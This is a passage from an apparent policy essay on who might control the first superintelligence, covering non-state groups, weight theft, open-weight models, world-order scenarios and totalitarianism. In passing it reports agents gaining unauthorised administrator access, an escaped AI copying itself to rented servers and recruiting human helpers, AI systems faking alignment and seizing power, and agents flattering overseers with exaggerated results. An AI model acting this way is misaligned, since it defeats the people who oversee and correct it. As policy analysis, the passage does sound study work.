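Forethought proposes different access rules for each capability. It would share skill in political strategy widely, because most uses are harmless and a monopoly would be dangerous. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research, so that they could find any hidden loyalty an executive planted. Weapons design would remain restricted and be overseen by several branches of government. These distinctions answer much of the objection about misuse, but they assume that developers can separate the capabilities. A superintelligence good enough at general reasoning to advise every political party might also be able to design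 weapons, and only its safeguards would stop it from doing so for anyone who asked.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release and tried limited sharing instead. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. This protected far more people than keeping the model secret would have. However, Anthropic, a private company, decided by its own criteria which organisations could defend themselves first.

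## A terrorist, religious or criminal group without a state

Terrorist movements, religious sects and criminal gangs have no laboratory that could build a superintelligence and no legal power over the companies that might. Some are rich, however, and some have members who will do whatever their leader asks. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who think even a non-state actor could take over the world if it reached superintelligence first. A group's chance of doing so depends on what it can build, steal or download, and its goals would determine what happened next.

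### Destruction and rule

Most warnings about AI and terrorism are about destruction. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, for example, studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Such an attack might kill a great many people without putting the attackers in charge of anything.

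*AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a 2025 workshop for Canadian officials and AI experts, lists attacks by "rogue actors" separately from "global tyranny". It associates misuse with a future in which AI barely improves, and tyranny with one in which a single controllable superintelligence exists.

Only a group that wants to rule could create a new world order. It has to stay in command for years while governments and companies try to catch up, and it needs a working economy, whether people or machines do the work. A group that wants to destroy has to succeed only once, and it can do so with a less capable system than everyone else's.

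Criminal gangs mostly want money, and they need a functioning society to take it from. Some tax and police whole neighbourhoods, but few show interest in governing a country. Religious and revolutionary movements more often want to govern one, as Islamic State did. A sect may both hope for a catastrophe and plan to govern the survivors.

### What a group would need

The table compares the leading AI developers with a rich and well-organised group. The entries for the group are rough guesses.

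| Requirement | Leading developers in 2026 | A group without a state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Their own models, including unreleased ones | Open models, some months behind |
| Compute | Hundreds of thousands of advanced chips | Perhaps a few thousand, mostly rented |
| Electricity | Sites that draw around a gigawatt | A few megawatts without attracting attention |
| Skilled people | Thousands | Dozens |
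| Secrecy | Useful against competitors | Essential for survival |
| Time | Years, with investors' support | Until the police notice |

A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

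A training run costs less than a data centre, because a developer can reuse the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, though it labels the figure speculative. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would need 160,000 of them for three months. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $700 million. If the largest runs have kept growing 4.5-fold a year, one at the end of 2026 would cost about eight times as much at the same hourly price.

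Some good models take far less computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $8 million on the same assumptions. That leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. A rich group could probably pay for the final training run, but the resulting model would be much like Kimi K2.5, which it could download for free.

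Even a rich group would find it hard to keep its project secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellite images would easily reveal an undeclared data centre. They also want governments to license sales of advanced chips, and manufacturers to make chips that check their own location and shut down if smuggled abroad. A group could get around some of these obstacles by renting chips through front companies, though this would work better for a thousand chips than for a hundred thousand.

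### Building one, and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what such a group can do with money and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. By 1994 the sect had its own "ministries", modelled on those of the government Asahara hoped to replace. US Senate investigators later estimated its assets at about $1 billion, which may be too high. The sect had recruited chemists, doctors and engineers, some from Japan's best universities.

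Aum used these resources to build a plant to make nerve agent by the tonne, but the plant never worked as intended. Its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 people killed and more than 5,000 injured. The attack caused terror across Japan but brought Asahara no closer to governing the country. Police raided the sect two days after the attack and arrested him in May.

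Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a CNAS study. They found that the sect's scientists often lacked the practical skill that comes from experience. Its strict hierarchy let it start and fund weapons programmes quickly, but also distorted their development, because followers find it hard to tell a guru that his plan is failing. Still, the sect survived repeated failures and accidents for years, partly because the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation.

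Hendrycks and colleagues use Aum to show what a group with limited expertise could do, and warn that AI could give a similar group step-by-step help. Aum had more expertise than this suggests, but AI might well supply the practical knowledge it lacked. A group using AI could also need fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who might go to the police. Aum is therefore a poor guide to the future of terrorism, and its failures are less reassuring if a later group can ask an AI what went wrong.

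Aum is a better guide to such a group's chances of building a superintelligence, although its task was easier. Chemists had known how to make sarin since the 1930s, whereas nobody has yet shown how to make a superintelligence. Using AI for research would make a group more capable, but it wouldn't help the group catch up with companies that do the same with better models and far more chips.

This could change if someone found a way to build a superintelligence with a few hundred chips. Money would then matter much less, and a small secretive group might get there first. But thousands of universities, start-ups and hobbyists might also get there first, and they would far outnumber terrorist groups.

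### Stealing the weights

Stealing a trained model would save a group nearly all the cost of training one. Aum Shinrikyo attempted a similar kind of theft. According to Senate investigators, its members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries research centre in 1994 to look for weapons technology, helped by an employee who belonged to the sect.

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal or misuse a model's weights and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, whom they assumed to be about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fifth should stop the most capable states, with a thousand experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. They concluded that no company could reach the fifth level at the time,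 and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Most evidence of how well laboratories have done since then comes from the laboratories themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic said its new security standard should protect its weights from most attackers, including terrorist organisations and organised criminals. The standard did not cover states that targeted the company, or sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that handled the weights. A year later, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which suggests that security that looks good on paper can fail where nobody is watching closely.

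One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave its systems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Stealing it would take under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which gives the company time to notice.

Attackers have also become better equipped since the RAND study. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A gang can now buy work that used to require a specialist. Companies can also use AI to defend themselves, but they have to protect every system that could lead to the weights, because a thief needs only one way in.

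Hendrycks and colleagues would aim for security that stops well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. They think trying to stop superpowers as well could take years and drive away foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the workforce. This is a sensible target for the danger from groups without a state, but it offers less protection against governments.

A thief would normally get a copy after the company had the original, perhaps only days later, and would have far fewer chips to run it on. If the company has a million chips and the thief has a thousand, the company can do in a day what takes the thief almost three years, provided the work divides evenly between chips. The thief could be the first to control a superintelligence only in unusual circumstances, such as when the company hadn't yet made the model obey or didn't realise what it had built. A group willing to act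 at once might then do great harm before anyone else had decided how to respond.

### Using openly released models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a group can get them without stealing them. How useful these models are depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their hacking skills in July 2026 and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

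| Source | Date | Abilities measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so these figures don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Its shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one from a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2, the best open model in AISI's test, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier.

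AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that when the two institutes jointly tested a newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. The comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so the real lag is longer than measured.

A group that relied on open models would not be the first to have superintelligence, even if those models lagged only slightly, because it would get each one after the developer and at the same time as everyone else. If the first superintelligence were itself an open model, whoever had the most compute to run it would benefit most, and that would not be a terrorist, religious or criminal group.

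The lag matters much less for destruction. A group can remove an open model's safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it. Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models and found that popular closed ones consistently refused to help plan attacks, while modified open ones refused far less often, according to HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*. According to the same article, people now strip the safeguards from the most powerful new models within three days of release, down from more than three weeks in 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less, so a model that is safe to publish only because few people can run it may not stay safe for long.

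### Taking over an institution

A group could also infiltrate an organisation that has a superintelligence or is about to build one. In the 1970s, members of the Church of Scientology took jobs in American government offices, including the tax authority, and copied files about the church. The FBI raided the church in 1977, and courts convicted eleven members, including the founder's wife. A religious organisation can evidently place people inside a powerful institution and keep them there for some time.

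Taking command of a laboratory's best model is much harder than copying files. It would require a senior member of staff, or someone able to plant a secret loyalty in the model during training. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a group has little time to get a young recruit promoted, so it would do better to convert someone who already has access. Criminals might try blackmail or kidnapping instead, but credentials obtained that way would work only until a colleague noticed and revoked them.

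A larger movement might take over a government by election or by force. It would gain that government's power over AI companies, which is great in the United States or China and very limited in most other countries.

Unlike theft or downloading, this route could give a group control of the first superintelligence, along with the compute to use it. It would also turn the group into insiders or a government, so the protections are largely the same as those against insiders and governments. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend safeguards in companies, countries and international bodies to stop any one faction from controlling AI. These work against a hidden sect as well as an ambitious chief executive, because they don't require anybody to guess the faction's motives.

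### Help from an AI that seeks allies

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI that had escaped from its developer could copy itself to scattered data centres and fund itself through theft, as North Korea has done by stealing billions in cryptocurrency and other funds. The AI might still look for people to sign contracts, install hardware or guard a building. A sect could be useful for this because its members are used to following instructions without asking why, and some of them might come to worship the AI.

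The group would not have to defeat anyone's security, because the AI would already have done so. That AI might be the first superintelligence, but the group would not control it, because the AI would be an ally that could leave at any time.

An escaped superintelligence would also have better allies to choose from than terrorist or religious groups. Terrorist groups have few chips and attract the attention of intelligence services, while a respectable company has plenty of hardware and a legal reason to use it. Freelancers might do the physical work without knowing who had hired them. Sympathisers inside laboratories could be more useful still, and an employee willing to help would do more for the AI than a large religious group. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Rich Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, though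 holding that opinion is very different from helping a system to escape.

### The dispute over open release

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can deter each other with threats, but terrorists may not care about threats, so the only reliable protection is to keep dangerous capabilities away from them. They think the decision to publish a technology should depend on whether it favours attackers and how much damage an attack could do, and they would let technology that favours defenders spread widely. In their view, AI often favours attackers in biology, where cures take longer to develop than new pathogens, and in infrastructure such as power grids, where operators may leave software unrepaired for years.

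They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than having a rival superpower steal it, because a superpower is much less likely to use it for terrorism. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

Supporters of open release worry more about monopoly. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can prevent a top-down system in which a government could interfere with access to information and services. AISI stresses the dangers of open models but agrees that they have benefits. Users can run them privately, researchers can study their weights, and no provider can alter or withdraw them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends that many parties keep access to frontier AI to guard against concentrated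 power, although several companies could provide that access without publishing weights.

The two sides also disagree about defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

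Open models protect better against dependence than against domination. A small country that runs its own model can keep its hospitals working if an American company cuts it off, but that model would do little to restrain a company with a superintelligence and a million chips, especially if an intelligence explosion had widened the company's lead. Open models would still be useful to terrorists despite that lead, because terrorists don't need to match the company. The case for publishing the best models therefore gets weaker as models become more dangerous.

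Delaying the release of a model's weights also leaves more options open, because a developer can publish them later if the model turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall them once they have been widely downloaded. A temporary restriction could, however, become a permanent monopoly. Governments could reduce that risk by setting an expiry date that gives defenders time to prepare, after which a developer or regulator would have to justify keeping the weights secret.

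Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot and Tencent have already reduced the offensive hacking skills of recent models, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights. China's draft ban covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and might also restrict exports of "world-leading" language models. Since Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, the ban could do more than any American rule to limit what terrorists can download. It would also make everyone outside China more dependent on a few American companies.

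### Compared with governments and insiders

Insiders at a leading AI company are the most likely to control the first superintelligence, because they would already be giving the system orders when it became superintelligent. Governments are the next most likely, since they can take command from a company if they notice in time and can make its engineers cooperate. They would move ahead of the insiders if progress were slow or the state ran the project itself. A group without a state is much less likely than either. No one can calculate its chance, but a few per cent would be a generous guess, and most of that comes from the possibility that its members become insiders or take over a government.

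The ranking is different for mass destruction. A government has cities and an economy to lose, and an executive who wants to rule the world needs it to survive. A sect that welcomes the apocalypse has neither reason to hold back. It could also act long before anyone had a superintelligence, using an open model that was months out of date.

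## The world orders that could follow and the assumptions behind them

Knowing who controls the first superintelligence would not be enough to predict the world order that follows. Two governments could use the same system to create completely different orders, and a government and a company could create much the same one.

### Four questions about a world order

A world order is the lasting arrangement of power and rules that determines who makes decisions for the world as a whole and who has to live with them. Four questions are enough to tell most orders apart:

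1. How many centres of power are there?
2. Who takes part in decisions?
3. How far does rule reach into people's private lives?
4. Can anyone undo it?

Today there are nearly 200 states, a few of them much stronger than the rest. They differ in whether citizens choose the government and in how much they police opinions. This arrangement has changed several times in the past century.

The number of centres of power in a world order does not determine how free its people are, although debates about superintelligence concentrate on that number. A singleton, which has only one centre, could be a federation of free countries or a global tyranny, and a multipolar world could consist of fifty dictatorships. From day to day, most people would care more about whether they had a say in government and whether the police read their messages. In the long run it matters most whether anyone can undo the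 order, because lock-in would make its founders' mistakes permanent.

### How researchers built their scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assumed in the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They drafted a few scenarios from existing research, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then expanded the set to eight. Their method, assumption-based planning, requires listing what must be true for a given future to happen, so that readers can watch for signs that an assumption is failing. The eight scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and who gains from it.

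| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor in the lead | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Cold War 2 counts as a gain for America's adversaries because AGI erases the American lead over China, leaving the two level. Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their consequences, not their likelihood, and they warn that their interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have paid too much attention to technology. They also sort the futures into columns only by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. They considered a future in which both sides grow stronger at everyone else's expense, but merged it into the first two columns,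 even though most of the world's people live on neither side.

Scenarios can also become outdated quickly. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) sorted futures by whether American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium controlled AI. They wrote that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control. By 2025 the RAND team saw control of advanced chips as a way for governments to influence how many actors get AGI.

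The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the scenarios in *The future of AI* by starting from causes. Its staff listed 25 developments that could change policy decisions and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. These included whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast, whether one developer is a year ahead of all others, and whether anyone has a reliable method of alignment. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest by similarity and consulted outside experts. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025 and produced five scenarios with two endings each.

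| Scenario | What happens | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and smaller models spread | A bright winter: AI is useful and fairly harmless | Decentralised mayhem: hackers exploit an open model |
| Big AI | Five American companies dominate | The agent economy: Europe has an alternative | Silicon blackmail: Europe has none |
| Diplomacy | A model escapes and governments cooperate | Licensed utopia: a treaty licenses advanced AI | Unstable pause: rivalry wears down an agreement |
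| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects | Hot war: they fight over Taiwan | Multipolar world: three blocs keep a tense truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | The cognitive revolution: AI governs, mostly to people's benefit | Loss of control: AI seizes power for its own ends |

The number of scenarios with a given ending does not indicate how likely that ending is. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". It also aimed for about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, similarly combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios.

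Neither RAND nor CFG describes a world ruled by one person, so their scenarios are more useful for thinking about states, companies and uncontrolled AI than about a chief executive or president who takes sole power.

### Six orders

Totalitarian and theocratic orders are only part of the range. The table applies the four questions to six others.

| Order | Centres of power | Who decides | Reach into private life | Who could undo it |
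|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant democracy | One | One country's voters and officials | Limited at home if courts hold, uncertain abroad | Its own voters |
| A company or a few owners | One, or a small cartel | Owners and executives | Detailed knowledge of customers, less interest in their beliefs | A strong state or a rival supplier |
| Shared international control | One for AI, many for everything else | Member governments | Mostly up to each member | Members, by amending the treaty or leaving |
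| A balance among several powers | Several | Each power's rulers | Varies between powers | Any major power, perhaps by war |
| Rule by AI | One or several | AI systems | As far as the systems' goals require | Probably nobody |
| A well-meaning sole ruler | One | One person | As far as the ruler likes | The ruler |

RAND's scenario for a dominant democracy is called "The New '90s." AI turns out to be better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development. Foreign rivals get AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use, and Washington decides who else may have it. Americans could remain free, but more than 95% of humanity would depend on a government it could not vote out. Pavel and colleagues compare the US position with Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, though they admit that the historical parallels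 are weak. Britain is still a useful warning, because it extended the vote to more of its own people during the nineteenth century while ruling India without Indians' consent.

A company could dominate without an army. In *Silicon blackmail*, two American AI companies suspend their services in Europe in 2027 over regulation. The other three later hint that they will leave too. The European Commission refuses to give in, and within weeks is struggling to keep essential digital services running. The companies do not have a superintelligence. Their agents cannot come up with promising scientific hypotheses, and much of the companies' power comes from cloud computing, phones and office software that customers cannot easily replace. In *The agent economy*, a European developer has a competitive model. One American company carries out its threat to leave, the other four stay, and Europe copes.

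Licensed utopia is the most hopeful version of shared control. In this scenario, the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031 that lets licensed companies develop AI up to a certain capability. Members review the limit each year and can raise it by a large majority. The companies pay a 25% tax, which the treaty divides among members according to population and need. Even with the treaty in place, a country outside it tries to steal a model, and two researchers give up secrets under blackmail. The treaty also comes after researchers have learned to detect deception in AI and largely solved alignment, and governments would find it much harder to negotiate before then.

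RAND's interviewees disagreed about whether such cooperation was realistic. Some wanted a single international laboratory, while others preferred that the United States and trusted partners lead permanently.

A balance among several powers can arise without much trust. In CFG's Multipolar world, China blockades Taiwan, both sides come close to nuclear war, and they agree to pause some military AI programmes. European and neutral mediators help set up inspections. The European Union then argues that it needs its own advanced AI to understand what its inspectors see, and becomes the third bloc. Because inspectors cannot reliably distinguish ordinary use of a model from secret training, governments restrict commercial AI so severely that markets crash. Everyone hopes to avoid war for two more years, until tamper-proof chips can replace the old ones.

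This would preserve some independence for the blocs but not necessarily for anyone else. In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to make other countries dependent on their own AGI. Sarah Kreps is more optimistic about competition, and argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) says stability would need deliberate work and calls for a global security architecture to maintain it.

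Rule by AI could begin with people approving whatever the machines recommend. Pavel and colleagues point to automation bias, the habit of deferring to an imperfect system, which is more common when people have to decide quickly or cannot easily check the answer. In CFG's Take-off, AI systems run whole organisations by 2030, and managers approve their proposals because the AI is nearly always right. The scenario has two endings, and someone living in 2030 could not tell which was coming. In The cognitive revolution, the systems regularly consult people and make them richer, but also use resources on mathematical problems they have come to value for their own sake. In Loss of control, the systems were only pretending to be aligned. They bargain with one another and build a joint successor, which confines the surviving humans to comfortable enclaves with a combined area the size of North America.

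CFG calls life in the enclaves a "benevolent dictatorship". A human ruler might offer a much better life. If a chief executive used the first superintelligence to cure most diseases and end poverty, then left people to live as they liked, most would be better off than they are today. But nobody could stop the ruler if he made a terrible mistake, and he might never hear about it, since dictators' subordinates tend to tell them what they want to hear.

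Pavel and colleagues suggest that a loyal and truthful AGI could solve this problem, but truthfulness is hard to guarantee. CFG imagines AI agents that exaggerate how promising their experiments look because flattering answers earn better ratings in training. A ruler who rewarded agreement could teach his AGI adviser the same habit. There is also a moral objection, familiar from republican political philosophy, that people who live under a master are unfree even if he is kind.

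### Six assumptions behind domination

Predictions that one holder will dominate the world for good usually depend on six assumptions:

1. The system obeys its holder.
2. One project pulls far ahead.
3. The holder stays united.
4. Others do not stop it.
5. The holder wants to rule.
6. The rule outlives its founder.

If each of the six assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of lasting domination is about 26%. The other 74% includes some bad outcomes, because the world that results depends on which assumption fails.

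If the system doesn't obey, the most likely result is rule by AI. People might still stop it if they noticed early enough. In The AGI Coup, by the time they notice, they depend on the systems too heavily to turn them off.

If no project pulls far ahead, the outcome depends largely on how much AGI costs. If it is expensive, a few powers balance one another, as in the Cold War 2 scenario. If it is cheap, the result is The Wild Frontier, where companies, criminals and political radicals have their own AGI systems and states exhaust themselves trying to deal with them. CFG counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead, and judging by released models, no developer had that lead in late 2026.

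If the holder of the first superintelligence is divided, it may lose its monopoly. In CFG's Take-off, the American president worries about how much power the company FrontierAI is accumulating, and asks its chief executive to give the public access to its secret model. The chief executive refuses until the model persuades him. Within months, a Chinese competitor has released superintelligent systems too. If factions each commanded part of an army of machines, a quarrel between them could instead end in civil war. A constitution could also deliberately split command between several institutions, in which case the country might dominate others while its own citizens remain free.

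Other states may intervene before the leader is ready. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears permanent inferiority and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. In CFG's Arms race, the result depends on decisions made within a few weeks in 2028. In one ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan and the war spreads to data centres. In the other, China only blockades the island, and the crisis leads to a truce. A successful intervention might therefore produce a balance of power, but it might also destroy most of what is worth ruling.

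Cooperation is another way to stop a leader. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explore how dangers that threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for states to cooperate. RAND and CFG both imagine an accident that gets governments to act. In CFG's Diplomacy, a model called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams and small thefts. Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda. The Hugging Face incident was a real warning of a similar kind, though the agents had a different aim. More than four months later, governments had a voluntary accord and had held some talks, but there were no binding limits on what anyone could build. One case proves little, but it suggests that CFG was too optimistic about how much a single warning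 would achieve.

A holder that does not want to rule could share the system, put it under international control or sell its services. But to stay safe, it would have to prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence, which would mean inspecting large data centres worldwide and punishing governments that refused. Enforcing this would already involve a good deal of governing, so a reluctant holder could end up with a world government it never meant to create, especially if each new threat seemed to justify slightly more control.

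Finally, the founder may die without a successor who can keep the system together. Alexander the Great's generals fought over and divided his empire after his death in 323 BC, and rival heirs could fight over a superintelligence in a similar way. A good ruler may also be followed by a bad one. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom historians generally consider conscientious, left the throne to his son Commodus, who ruled badly and was murdered. Even if every good ruler had a 90% chance of choosing an equally good successor, good rule would survive ten successions only about 35% of the time. An AI that kept enforcing the founder's instructions could prevent this decline, but it would also preserve the founder's errors.

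### Why the actor does not settle the order

Each kind of holder suggests a particular order, though other outcomes are possible in every case.

| First holder | Order it most readily suggests | What could lead to another order |
|---|---|---|
| A democratic government | One dominant democracy | Leaders use emergency powers to end real elections, or share control by treaty |
| An authoritarian government | A totalitarian order | Rivals keep up and form a balance, or its leaders have limited aims |
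| A company | Rule by its owners | The state takes command, or customers find another supplier |
| A few insiders | Rule by one person, well-meaning or not | Colleagues or courts regain command in time |
| A group without a state | An order built on its beliefs, perhaps theocratic | States defeat it, or it wants destruction and not government |
| Several states together | Shared international control | One member seizes the system, or the members split into blocs |
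| Nobody | Rule by AI | People regain control and halt development |

CFG's Big AI shows how loose these links are. The same American companies can threaten the European Union in one ending but have to compete in the other, mainly because Europe has its own supplier there. Authoritarian Advantage is also less simple than its title suggests. China gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East without conquering them. It offers surveillance technology, investment and access to compute while unemployment and unrest keep the United States busy at home. An elected government could buy the same surveillance tools and use them against its opponents.

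A democracy that controlled the first superintelligence might also remove its own restraints. RAND ran exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real officials might be more careful, but they would also be under much more pressure. Belief in a first-mover advantage can therefore weaken democratic checks when a country most needs them.

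The type of actor that controls the first superintelligence still matters because it affects which checks exist at the start. A democracy usually has courts and a legislature that can refuse a leader, while a sect may have nothing to restrain its guru except the guru's own conscience. But checks help only if they still constrain whoever commands the superintelligence.

The holder's values matter most when nobody can refuse their orders. With strong courts and divided command, an ambitious president and a modest one might govern in fairly similar ways. Without these checks, one person's views about religion, punishment or how many children people should have could become policy for billions of people. Checks are also much easier to examine in advance than values, because outsiders can find out how many people must approve an instruction before the system carries it out, but not what a chief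 executive will want after ten years without opposition.

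## A lasting totalitarian order

In a totalitarian order, one leader or party rules, enforces an ideology, and leaves people almost no private life. The term doesn't imply that the regime is large or long-lasting. No such regime has survived for a century, but some researchers think advanced AI could eliminate the problems that ended earlier ones.

### What makes rule totalitarian

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that Hitler's and Stalin's regimes differed in kind from older tyrannies. A tyrant stops his subjects from acting together in public but mostly leaves them alone at home. Totalitarian rulers also destroy private life, because they want to remake people to fit an ideology that claims to explain all of history. Arendt noticed that their terror grew after they had defeated their opponents, when an ordinary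 tyrant could have relaxed.

The sociologist Juan Linz had lived in Spain under Francisco Franco. He realised that Franco's regime was neither a democracy nor much like Hitler's or Stalin's, as the political scientist James Loxton recounts in Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*. Linz called such regimes authoritarian. They tolerate some independent groups, such as churches and business associations, have no elaborate ideology and are content if people stay out of politics. A totalitarian regime tolerates no independent groups and demands enthusiasm. Most dictatorships are closer to Franco's than to Stalin's.

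The table applies the definition to two historical regimes and three imaginary ones.

| Case | Do rulers answer to anyone? | Do they enforce an ideology? | Do they control private life? | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | No | Yes | Almost completely | Totalitarian |
| Spain under Franco | No | Only loosely | In part | Authoritarian |
| A kind ruler who watches everyone but punishes only violence | No | No | They watch it but leave it alone | Authoritarian, with mass surveillance |
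| A cruel dictator who jails rivals and ignores everybody else | No | No | No | Authoritarian |
| An elected world government | Yes | No | No | A singleton, but a democratic one |

A kind ruler who reads every message but lets people worship, argue and criticise him as they like is not a totalitarian, even if being watched makes them uneasy. But he has already built much of what a totalitarian would need, and a successor with an ideology could start using it immediately.

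Every totalitarian regime so far has been violent, though the definition does not require violence. The economist Bryan Caplan explains why these regimes used violence in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). People do not want to change radically, so rulers have to threaten them, and the threats are credible only if rulers carry out a great many of them. Some people cannot change even if they want to. An aristocrat, for example, cannot acquire working-class parents. Caplan points out that drugs or genetic engineering might one day make people so docile that a regime could achieve its aims without much brutality, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Arendt considered terror the essence of totalitarian rule, so she might not have called such a regime totalitarian. It still fits the definition used here, because people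 would be no freer to live differently than they were under Stalin.

### Why earlier regimes did not last

Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that totalitarian regimes were short-lived by accident rather than by nature, in which case later rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. He admits that there are very few cases to judge by, since the whole Soviet bloc collapsed in what was basically a single event. Four things have ended these regimes or limited what they could do: dependence on subordinates, the deaths of leaders, foreign rivals, and poor information.

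In December 1989 Romania's army changed sides during an uprising, and within days a firing squad shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems would not have to fear such a defection. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that AI surveillance could make resistance nearly impossible to organise.

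Caplan worries less about surveillance, because totalitarian regimes were extremely stable without it as long as their leaders stayed committed. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan thinks the main threat to such a regime comes from secret sceptics who rise through the ruling party, so he expects technology to matter most if it can expose them. His examples are brain scans and genetic tests, and Clare mentions AI that detects lies.

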